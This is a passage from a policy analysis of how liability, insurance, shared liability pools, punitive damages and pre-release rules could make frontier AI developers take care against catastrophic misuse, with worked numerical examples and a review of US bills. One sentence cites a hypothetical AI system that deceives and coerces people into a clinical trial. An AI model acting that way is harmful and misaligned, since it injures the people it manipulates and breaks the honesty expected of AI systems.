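To estimate the risk, the government would regularly survey experts, including those at the developers. It would reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% say the chance of a disaster is above 1%, but respondents predicted on average that only 15% would. Those who gave this answer would earn more. People tend to expect others to share their opinions, so someone who holds an opinion has reason to think the rest of the group underestimates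 how common it is. Each person therefore expects to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as enough of the others do.

A developer would still want to understate its own risk to reduce its fee. Trout suggests making the rewards for honesty very large, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Ignoring them would exclude the people who know most about the model but keep the answers of competitors, who would benefit from the developer paying a high fee. Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers and would fine anyone who colluded. But the independent experts might not know what precautions a developer had taken. The method also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so it can't correct a mistake that most experts share.

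The government could use the fees to support safety research. Developers would choose which projects to fund, and the government would add more to those with many contributors. This would help fund research that benefits every developer but that none wants to pay for alone.

The fee's timing is also a problem, because the developer pays before training but may not decide how to release the model until later. In the example, expected harm is 50 with careful hosting and 200 if the developer publishes the weights. If the fee assumed careful hosting, the government would need to charge another 150 when the developer published the weights.

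## Can others be made to pay, or developers be charged through smaller harms?

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay in advance for harm that it couldn't pay for afterwards. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes instead that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the other frontier developers would together owe the victims whatever it couldn't pay. He models this on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover claims against a failed insurer.

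### Making competitors share the bill

Suppose five developers have assets of $5 billion each. If one of them causes the $10 billion harm, it pays $5 billion and the other four split the rest equally, paying $1.25 billion each. Victims recover everything, but the developer that caused the harm still loses only its own $5 billion, so under strict liability it still spends $34.7 million on care, which leaves a 1% risk of the harm.

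Friedman would set each developer's share according to its riskiness, using a formula based on inputs such as computing power, number of parameters and revenue from AI products. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, also charges banks by formula. If the formula captured each developer's real risk, a developer that took more care would owe less whenever another member failed. In the example, each of the five would then spend 62.6 on care, and expected harm from each release would fall from 100 to about 57.

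But computing power and revenue mostly measure a developer's size, so a formula based on them would give developers no new reason to take care. A government indemnity fee based only on computing power has the same problem. To reward care, a pool would have to measure it, which is as hard for a pool as for an insurer.

Friedman also expects members to watch and discipline each other. In the example, the other four together expect to pay 50 for the developer that spends 34.7 on care. If it spent 69.3 instead, they would save 25. The change would cost that developer another 34.7 and save it 25. If the others paid it a little over 9.7, it would agree, and all five would be better off.

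Each of the four saves only 6.25, so none would pay the 9.7 alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. In this small group, two could share the cost. In a pool of twenty, each of the other nineteen would save only about 1.3, so at least eight would have to share it. Inspecting a competitor also takes money and access to its secrets.

Sharing safety tools is a more promising form of cooperation because it can cost little. Under Friedman's scheme, a developer that gave away such a tool would gain something from every competitor that became safer.

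Members could also use their agreements to restrain competition. An agreement to delay a dangerous model might protect the public, but it might also shield members' existing products from competition. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would be upheld under the rule of reason, which American courts use to weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law to remove doubt. An exemption would reduce the legal risk of signing useful agreements, but unless it were narrow, it would also make anticompetitive ones harder to challenge.

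The members would also share an interest in defeating the victims' lawsuit. Normally a competitor might testify that the defendant had skipped a precaution everyone else took, but a competitor that would have to pay part of the judgment has a reason to say the precaution was unusual.

### Newcomers and outsiders

A newcomer with assets of 500 would take no care and leave the pool to pay an expected 190. Existing members would therefore have a legitimate reason to keep it out, as well as a commercial one. If members formed a mutual insurer to cover their new liability, as Friedman suggests, they could set minimum safety standards that no newcomer could meet. A regulator would struggle to tell which reason was behind a given standard. Someone else's accident could also ruin the newcomer, because a tenth of a 5,000 shortfall would take all 500 of its assets.

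Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* treats membership as a separate design question, but for open weights, membership may decide whether the scheme works. A pool limited to frontier developers wouldn't cover a small company that retrains and republishes someone else's model, while one that included such companies would collect almost nothing from them and pay for nearly all the harm they caused. Members could demand tests before another member published its weights, but after publication they would have no more control over the copies than the developer has.

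Sharing the bill could also create moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only once the responsible developer has exhausted its own assets. But he worries that bankruptcy might destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough or send its staff to less scrupulous competitors, so he considers making the others pay sooner. That could severely weaken the developer's incentive to take care. If the pool took over after the first 2,500, the developer with 5,000 would spend nothing on care and expected harm would double to 200. Friedman suggests treating the pool's payment as a loan to the developer, which would restore the incentive if the developer survived long enough to repay it.

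He adds that judgment-proof developers already create moral hazard at the public's expense, and that shifting the cost to competitors at least gives someone a reason to object. This is the best argument for the scheme, but it holds only while the competitors can pay. Five companies with as much money as Anthropic would together have about $1.06 trillion, one-fifteenth of the $16 trillion estimate of Covid-19's cost.

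### Lenders that can't see what they are paying for

The law could instead hold the companies that finance or supply the developer liable. Shavell suggests making another party liable for harm caused by a judgment-proof injurer if that party has some control over the injurer's behavior. The other party can then insist on more care to protect its own money.

Without that control, liability can make accidents more likely. Rohan Pitchford showed this in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, a 1995 article about polluting firms. A lender that must pay for its borrower's accidents charges more for the loan. The borrower pays the extra only if it avoids an accident, because an accident leaves it with nothing. It therefore has less to lose from an accident and takes less care. Pitchford favored making lenders liable for only part of the harm.

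In the running example the effect is tiny, because disasters are rare and the lender's extra charge is small. Full lender liability would reduce the care of a developer with 5,000 to lose from 34.7 to 34.1. The effect becomes serious when the harm is much larger than the developer. If the harm is 100,000, or $100 billion, the lender has to charge about 1,300 to cover its risk, which leaves the developer with only 3,700 to lose.

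| Who pays what the developer can't | Developer's care | Probability of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.7 | 1.00% | 1,000 |
| Lender that can't observe care | 19.6 | 1.35% | 1,352 |
| Lender that can observe care and charge accordingly | 184.4 | 0.05% | 50 |

Even the lender in the second row would prevent many bad releases, because the developer would release only a model worth at least 1,372 to it, up from 84.7. But the releases that went ahead would be more dangerous.

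Making only lenders with control liable has its own drawback, since a lender can avoid liability by giving up control. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), an American appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable for a borrower's hazardous waste if it was involved enough to influence how the borrower handled it. Congress narrowed this in 1996 to lenders that actually take part in management, so a lender is now safer if it stays out of how the borrower handles its waste.

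### Investors, cloud providers and hosts

Small shareholders in a public company have almost no control over what it releases, but a large corporate partner may have a good deal. Ramakrishnan cites a December 2025 complaint over the killing of Suzanne Adams. The complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. If that is true, Microsoft meets Shavell's condition as well as any outsider could. It could also pay a far larger judgment than most developers could.

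A cloud provider can switch off a model it hosts, and it could make safety tests a condition of the contract. Making the provider pay some of the victims' losses would also offset the money it could claim as a creditor if the developer failed. But a provider usually doesn't know what its customers' models can do. To find out, it would have to inspect their private work, and some of those customers compete with its own AI products. It also can't stop someone from running downloaded weights on another company's machines.

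A website that hosts open weights can refuse a model or take it down, but the uploader can then go to another site. A host also earns very little from any one free model. Suppose a releaser with assets of 500 uploads a model with an expected harm of 200. A fully liable host would expect to pay the 190 that the releaser could not cover, so it would refuse the model even if the public would gain 300 from it. In the United States, the host would probably invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from many claims over what their users post.

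A host could reasonably have a narrower duty, such as removing a model after credible warnings that someone had stripped its safeguards for criminal use. Under negligence law, a court could consider whether the host ignored an obvious danger, without making it liable for everything its users upload.

*Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) offers states a draft bill that authorizes joint and several liability across the AI value chain. Under that rule, a victim can collect the whole judgment from any one of the liable companies, which can then seek contributions from the others, as Weil explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A developer would then pay for the failures of a poor company that adapted its model. This gives the developer a reason to choose its business partners carefully, but a developer that publishes its weights can't choose who adapts its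 model.

A second bill from the same organization, the Future of Life Institute (2026), puts liability for catastrophic harm on frontier developers alone and exempts deployers, startups and university researchers. Trout also wants developers to bear the liability alone, because he thinks they can reduce the risk most cheaply. This seems right for hosted models, but with open weights the exemption would protect a startup that carelessly removed a model's safeguards and republished it.

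### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Weil's own proposal would still make the developer pay, but before a disaster happens. Nobody can collect full damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts, but the same model may first cause a smaller harm that the developer can pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that the court add punitive damages in that smaller case, to charge the developer for the larger risk it took. According to Ramakrishnan, the article is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, with a subtitle that still mentions punitive damages.

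*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would let each victim collect another $20 million.

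In the running example, suppose that a release creates an unpayable risk with an expected cost of 50, and that the developer would pay nothing if the disaster happened. The same release has a 10% chance of causing a smaller, related harm of 20, such as an attack on a single company. If the court adds 500 to the damages for the smaller harm, the developer expects to pay an extra 50, exactly the cost it would otherwise ignore. (A developer that would lose 5,000 of its own in a 10,000 disaster already counts half of that cost, so the right addition for it is 250.)

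Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for the extra damages owed to each plaintiff:

S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A).

N is the expected cost of the unpayable harm, C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total payable harm the developer should have expected. In the example, C_P is 20 and C_T is 10% of 20, or 2. Without the last fraction, S is 50 × 20/2, or 500.

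Weil later describes C_T as the payable harm the system has actually done. C_T would then be 20, and the extra damages would fall to 50. The developer's expected payment would be only 5, because the smaller harm happens only one time in ten. His clinical trial example has the same flaw. It charges the full $2 billion once, which is enough only if the trial was certain to go wrong.

### Do the precautions overlap?

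The last fraction in the formula accounts for how closely the plaintiff's harm and the unpayable risk are related. The elasticity E_P equals 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the unpayable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the unpayable risk by only 10%. E_A is the average elasticity for all the payable harms.

For example, a model might cause two smaller harms, each with a 10% chance of costing 10: a small outbreak of self-spreading malware, with an elasticity of 1, and a wave of fraudulent emails, with an elasticity of 0.2. The formula adds about 417 to the damages for the malware and 83 to those for the emails. The developer still expects to pay a total of 50 in added damages, but it gains more by preventing the malware outbreak, which resembles the disaster.

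The elasticities matter mainly because juries will rely on rough estimates of N. If juries could measure N exactly, any precaution that reduced the unpayable risk would reduce the damages directly. With rough estimates, a developer that doesn't expect the jury to notice its work on rare disasters will concentrate on avoiding the lawsuit. The fraction also doesn't correct for this when every smaller harm is a poor guide to the unpayable risk, because it compares each harm only with the average. If the model's only payable harm were fraudulent email, the fraction would equal 1 and the extra damages would be as large as for malware.

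The developer may then prevent only the small incidents. Suppose it can spend 10 on a filter that halves the chance of the smaller harm but does nothing about the disaster. If juries keep awarding 500, the filter saves it 25 in expected punitive damages. In principle, Weil's formula fixes this, because the award should double to 1,000 once the incident is half as likely. But the jury would have to recognize that the incident it was judging had been unlikely, which hindsight bias makes harder.

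Even if a jury sets the award correctly, a developer with limited assets may be unable to pay it. If the filter cut the chance of the smaller harm to 0.5%, the right award would be 10,000, and a developer with only 5,000 would again be judgment-proof.

Chen and Hua reach a similar conclusion in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*. They formally model products such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents and might also cause social harm too large for anyone to pay for. In their model, making companies pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can benefit society. A well-designed rule can produce the ideal result if the same research reduces both kinds of risk, but not if companies must do separate research to reduce the extreme risk.

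### Would courts allow it, and could juries do it?

Weil would drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which he says state courts or legislatures could do. Constitutional limits are harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy due process. With punitive damages at nine times the ordinary damages, the court in the running example could add 180 instead of 500, and the developer would expect to pay 18 instead of 50. The clinical trial patients could collect $90 million, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion.

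The ratio isn't an absolute limit. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm if it had succeeded. This is the nearest precedent for Weil's proposal, but TXO had acted in bad faith. Charging a careless company two hundred times the actual damages for a disaster that never happened would go well beyond that ruling.

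Trout objects that courts' estimates of the unpayable risk would be erratic, and that a developer might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies in the AXRP interview that juries needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because what matters is the payment developers expect. That holds only for developers rich enough to pay the largest awards. If the correct award were 500, and juries awarded 1,000 half the time and nothing the other half, a rich developer would still expect to pay 500 per incident. A developer with only 500 would expect to pay 250, because it couldn't pay the full 1,000.

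Weil also argues that regulators need the same estimates, and must make them before they have seen the system fail. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rules avoid the problem, but juries would still depend on tests of what the model might do, and the developer runs many of those itself. The proposal could therefore strengthen the incentive Ramakrishnan describes for developers not to look for dangers that a plaintiff could later use against them. Weil's standard also covers risks the developer should have known about, but that helps only if someone else can show what a proper test would have found.

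### Does misuse give warnings?

Weil accepts that his proposal works badly for disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by warning shots, his term for smaller harms that a developer could pay for. He doubts that most disasters are like this. For misuse, whether warning shots are likely to come first probably depends on the kind of attack.

Cyberattacks vary widely in size. Criminals who use a model to break into small companies may well show that it could also be used to damage a power grid, and the companies would have losses to sue over. Even for cyberattacks, though, the precautions against small and large attacks may not overlap much. A filter that stops amateurs might prevent most small attacks but not stop a skilled group capable of a large one.

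Biological attacks may give no warning that a court could use. If the police arrest someone who has used a model to plan the release of a pathogen, the arrest is a very clear warning, but nobody has been hurt, so nobody can sue and the court has no ordinary damages to add to.

Open weights weaken the proposal further. If only one victim in five could trace a small attack to a model, the extra damages in the running example would have to rise from 500 to 2,500. Weil also assumes that the developer will withdraw a model after it causes a smaller harm, so that a court can deal with the risks of any new version separately. A developer that has published the weights can no longer withdraw the model when that warning comes.

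Courts cannot award damages for some effects of publishing a model. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by rushing out a system that causes harm. He thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for that harm, and says governments may need to regulate open release directly.

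## When do rules before release work better than liability afterwards?

A government can also act before an attack happens, by requiring developers to test their models and install safeguards, or to get permission before release. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for deciding whether such rules work better than liability: whether a public authority knows more about the risk than private parties do, whether those parties could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued for it, and how much each system costs to run.

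### Hosted and open-weight models compared

A developer usually knows more about its own model than a regulator does, which favors liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the examples of cutting down a tree and pasteurizing milk. No authority could know how likely a particular tree is to hit the neighbor's garage, so the law leaves that risk to liability. Regulators can prescribe how to pasteurize milk because the right way is fairly easy to find out.

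The developer of a hosted model can see what users ask for and change the filters every week, while a regulator's list of required filters would soon go out of date. This advantage in knowledge favors liability for hosted models. With open weights, the developer has less of an advantage because it sees little of what happens after publication. The main decisions, such as whether to test the model's resistance to tampering, also come before release, when a regulator can check them. A government may also know things that no developer does, such as which groups are trying to make biological weapons, and Shavell shows that a regulator with such knowledge can correct injurers who underestimate the risk. Knowledge therefore doesn't clearly favor either approach for open models.

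Ability to pay for harm depends more on the developer than on the form of release. Liability already gives a company as rich as Anthropic reason to take a $10 billion harm into account. Rules before release are more useful for small developers, and for any developer whose model could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in harm. Inability to pay is a more common problem with open weights because people with almost no money can modify and republish them. Fines don't solve this problem, since offenders can't pay more than they own, and Shavell notes that regulators may have to rely on criminal penalties.

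Rules before release have a clearer advantage for open-weight models, because attacks that use downloaded copies are harder to trace, so the developer is more likely to escape suit. A regulator can check a developer's tests before publication without knowing who will later misuse the model.

Liability generally costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only if harm occurs. Regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not anyone is hurt, as Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Suppose that lawsuits over a $10 billion attack would cost $1 billion, and that the chance of the attack is 0.5% with the best level of care. The expected legal cost is then $5 million per release. A review before release has to be paid for every time, so it is cheaper only if it costs less than $5 million.

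Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could examine each of them closely. An open model can have too many modified copies for a regulator to examine, so rules for open weights would have to concentrate on the first publication of a dangerous model.

When a rich developer hosts its model, these considerations favor relying mainly on liability, with rules before release to address the largest disasters. Such rules matter more for open-weight models, because victims have more trouble suing, those who release the models are often poorer, and nobody can recall a model after a mistake.

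### A minimum standard with liability above it

A government can use both rules before release and liability afterwards. Shavell's 1983 model assumes that some injurers could do more harm than others and that the regulator can't tell which, so it must set one standard for everyone, based on the average harm. This makes the less dangerous injurers spend too much on care and lets the more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability adjusts to each injurer's risk, but it is too weak if the injurer has limited assets or may escape suit.

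The running example, in millions of dollars, can show both problems. Suppose that half of all releases could cause 5,000 in harm and the other half 15,000, and that only the developer knows which kind it has. The average is 10,000, so the best single standard is still 69.3. Assume also that developers are strictly liable and that victims have an 80% chance of winning.

| Developers' assets | System | Care if harm is 5,000 | Care if harm is 15,000 | Average social cost |
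|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 or more | Liability alone | 23.5 | 78.4 | 113.5 |
| 15,000 or more | Rule alone | 69.3 | 69.3 | 119.3 |
| 15,000 or more | Liability and a floor of 34.7 | 34.7 | 78.4 | 112.8 |
| 5,000 | Liability alone | 23.5 | 23.5 | 148.5 |
| 5,000 | Rule alone | 69.3 | 69.3 | 119.3 |
| 5,000 | Liability and a floor of 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 119.3 |

For the richer developers, the best system combines liability with a floor of 34.7, half the ideal single standard. The floor makes the less dangerous releases safer, and liability makes developers go well beyond the floor when the possible harm is large. The average cost is 112.8, close to the lowest possible, 112.1.

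For developers with assets of 5,000, adding liability to the standard achieves nothing. It wouldn't make them exceed the standard, so the regulator can't lower it. Shavell proves more generally that when liability gives injurers enough incentive to exceed a standard, the regulator should set it lower than it would without liability. He also proves that liability adds nothing to a well-chosen standard when assets or the chance of suit are low enough.

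If half of the developers are rich and half have 5,000, the best single floor is about 60.2. The regulator should base it on the average harm from the releases the floor affects. That excludes dangerous releases by rich developers, because liability already makes those releases safer than the floor requires.

Shavell thinks the law often works roughly this way. Most risky activities are subject to both regulation and liability, safety requirements tend to be minimal, and a firm that meets them can usually still be liable. He adds that interest groups also influence these choices, so the law is unlikely to match the theory closely.

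### The harm that safety rules leave uncharged

Safety rules usually govern how a firm carries out an activity without limiting how much of it the firm does. Shavell gives the example of a factory that must install smoke scrubbers but may produce any amount. Some pollution gets past the scrubbers, and the factory pays nothing for it.

A developer that must spend 69.3 on care under a rule still does not pay for the remaining 50 of expected harm. If a release is worth 100 to the developer and nothing to anyone else, the developer will comply and release the model. Society loses 19.3, the same as under negligence.

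The regulator could refuse permission for such releases, but it would need to know what each release was worth, including its spillover benefits. It could instead charge a fee equal to the expected harm. Shavell points out that even firms with few assets can often pay such a fee. In the running example, a developer with 500 could spend 69.3 on required care and pay a fee of 50. The developer would then bear the full social cost of 119.3, though it could never pay damages of 10,000.

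The fee depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk. Weil doubts that a tax would work for AI as it might for carbon dioxide, because each ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, while the effect of a particular decision by an AI company is much harder to measure. If the regulator set the fee at 20 instead of 50, the release worth 100 would still go ahead. A fee could also charge rich developers twice. A strictly liable developer that is sure to pay for all the harm already expects to pay 50 in damages, so the government would need to subtract that amount from the developer's fee.

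### Should liability be a gap-filler or the main tool?

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that liability should fill the gap until the United States has proper regulation of frontier AI, and should support that regulation afterwards. If they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation. Court cases often take years and usually settle before a judge can clarify the law. Some harms, such as election interference, don't fit easily into a claim for injury or property damage.

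But they see several reasons to keep liability once the rules exist. Courts can judge new technology case by case, without waiting for an agency to update its requirements. Companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one regulator. The threat of damages gives developers another reason to obey rules that officials have trouble enforcing.

Weil replied in 2024 that liability should be the main tool, because it directly makes developers pay for the risks they create. He argues that regulators know less about frontier models than the companies do, so they will make some rules too strict and others too lax. He also argues that regulators are good at making companies adopt established safety practices but bad at making them look for new ones. Weil thinks this matters especially for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. In his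 view, no set of rules short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain capability could guarantee safety.

He also answers the complaint that courts are slow. Developers respond to the damages they expect, so a legislature that announced strict liability could change their behavior before any case reached judgment.

Weil's argument works best for developers that can pay. He says they would probably adopt any practice worth requiring if they expected to pay for the harm. But in the running example, a strictly liable developer with assets of 5,000 spends only half what it should on precautions, even if it knows exactly which ones are worthwhile.

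Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller harms and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy the insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself couldn't deploy the model. Weil admits that this is partly regulation before release. His position is closer to that of van der Merwe and colleagues than the titles of their articles suggest, since all of them would let somebody stop a dangerous release. Under Weil's system, an insurer or investor would usually do this instead of an official.

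Weil also accepts that liability can't solve every problem. A developer may be unable to protect its model from another country's hackers, however much it would lose from a theft, so he would consider security rules and direct help from the government. He would like a treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's tort judgments, but he doubts it is feasible.

Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the article that Weil criticized, moved closer to Weil's position for a time. In *The Wall Street Journal* in September 2024, he argued that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In 2026 he wrote that such capabilities were now emerging and that liability could no longer be the main way to deal with them.

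### Does liability discourage developers from looking for danger?

One of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for favoring rules before release is that liability can make it profitable for developers not to learn about their models' dangers. Test results can be evidence of care, but they may also help victims prove causation, and could expose a developer that knew of a danger to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan says makers of toxic substances and other dangerous products have long had the same incentive to avoid testing. Regulators often require those companies to test and report anyway. AI companies face much weaker requirements, and society depends on them for most of what it knows about the risks.

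In the earlier example, half of all models carried a 4% risk of the $10 billion harm, the other half carried none, and a reliable test cost 5. Suppose a release is worth 150 to the developer and nothing to anyone else, and victims of an untested model have a 20% chance of winning a lawsuit. If they can show the developer knew the model was dangerous, their chance rises to 60%.

A developer that can pay damages in full expects to gain 110 if it releases without testing, because its expected damages are only 40. If it tests and finds a danger, its expected damages from releasing the model are 240, so it withholds the model. A developer that tests therefore releases only half of its models and gains an average of 70. It gains more by not testing, although society would be better off if it tested.

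Advocates of strict liability could reply that victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness, so evidence of it would do the developer less damage. Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve only part of the problem, because such evidence would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would also do the developer more damage, since even a careful developer would have to pay. But Weil's argument about safety research suggests that strict liability could encourage developers to study the danger. If they must pay for harm that no established precaution would have prevented, they have a reason to look for new precautions. Whether strict liability encourages or discourages such research overall probably depends on how likely victims are to find the evidence themselves.

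Ramakrishnan suggests several changes legislatures could make. They could allow extra damages when a liable developer failed to investigate or disclose the harm, or did not hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, they could make officers and directors personally liable if the company did not hire such evaluators. They could impose similar penalties on a developer that skipped a precaution used by a comparable company, if that precaution might have prevented the catastrophe.

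In the example, extra damages for untested models would persuade the developer to test only if they more than doubled the award and the developer had more than $20 billion to lose. Personal liability might work better at poor companies, because managers would have their own money at stake. A law requiring the test would work whatever the company's assets, as long as someone checked that the developer had done it properly.

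Ramakrishnan himself doubts that changes to liability would be enough. He wants a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks, with officials or independent experts empowered to check. He and Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, wrote in a 2025 essay that one of the main tasks of frontier AI regulation is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks.

He also warns that liability may make a company more reckless after it has caused a disaster. While the lawsuit continues, the company may gamble on a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Suppose a developer with $5 billion has an 80% chance of losing everything in an existing case. In effect, it has only $1 billion to lose from a second disaster, which is too little to make it take any care under strict liability in the running example. A negligence rule may reduce this temptation, because a jury that learns of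 the new gamble may be less likely to believe the company was careful before. Regulators could also watch such a company more closely, while a court hearing the first case can do little about the second risk.

### Protection from suits in return for certification

Ball proposes letting developers choose to seek certification from specialized private bodies, with certified developers protected from suits over misuse. Ball hopes these bodies would have more technical knowledge than a government agency and could change their standards faster. If a body became too lenient, the government could withdraw its authority, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

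Certification would give developers more certainty than a negligence rule, under which a jury decides after an attack whether they were careful enough. Developers would also have one less reason to avoid testing, because victims couldn't use the results in a suit over misuse.

But the protection would remove the liability that makes developers exceed a minimum standard. In the example with two sizes of harm, a floor of 34.7 worked well with rich developers because liability made them spend 78.4 on the more dangerous releases. If meeting the floor protected them from suits, they would spend only 34.7 on those releases too, and expected harm from each would rise from 62.5 to 150. A certifying body that can't tell the releases apart would have to require 69.3 from everyone. A legislature that offers protection from suits therefore needs a stricter standard than one that leaves liability in place.

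Certification would also attract few of the developers that liability affects least. Suppose that the harm is again 10,000, that victims are sure to win under strict liability, and that certification requires 69.3 of care. A developer would join only if it had assets of at least about 3,679, the same level at which it would comply with a negligence standard. A developer with assets of 500 would never spend more than 10 to avoid being sued, so a voluntary scheme would still need compulsory rules for developers like that.

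### How American law combines the two

Few American laws so far require much of AI developers before release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under it. Employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting dangers, but the law gives victims of misuse no new claim. It also doesn't protect compliant developers from ordinary tort suits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also leaves enforcement to the attorney general and creates no private right to sue.

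According to Ramakrishnan, these laws require safety protocols against models that do things without human supervision that would be serious crimes if a person did them. The requirement applies whether the cause is malfunction or misuse. But California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a developer that cared only about money wouldn't spend the running example's $69.3 million on care to avoid it.

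The laws could have a larger effect through private suits. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat a company's violation of a safety law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Obeying the law usually doesn't prove that the company was careful, unless the legislature has said it does. A victim might therefore cite a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework, though a court could decide that a disclosure law sets no standard of care. This is close to Shavell's combination of a low regulatory floor with liability above it, although California's floor mostly requires paperwork.

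SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms and would have let the attorney general sue when harm resulted.

Other bills would limit private claims. A 2025 version of California's SB 813, which resembled Ball's proposal, would have given developers certified by a private body a defense against suits for personal injury or property damage. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress the same year, would protect developers that publish technical information about their models, but only when professionals such as doctors use those models to serve clients, so it would do little to protect a developer whose model helped a criminal.

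Congress could change the balance between rules and liability more by overriding state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Unlike an executive order, an act of Congress can abolish state tort claims. If the act overrode only state safety rules, victims could still sue for negligence. If it also barred their suits without creating federal rules, even a developer rich enough to pay damages would no longer have any legal reason to spend money on care.
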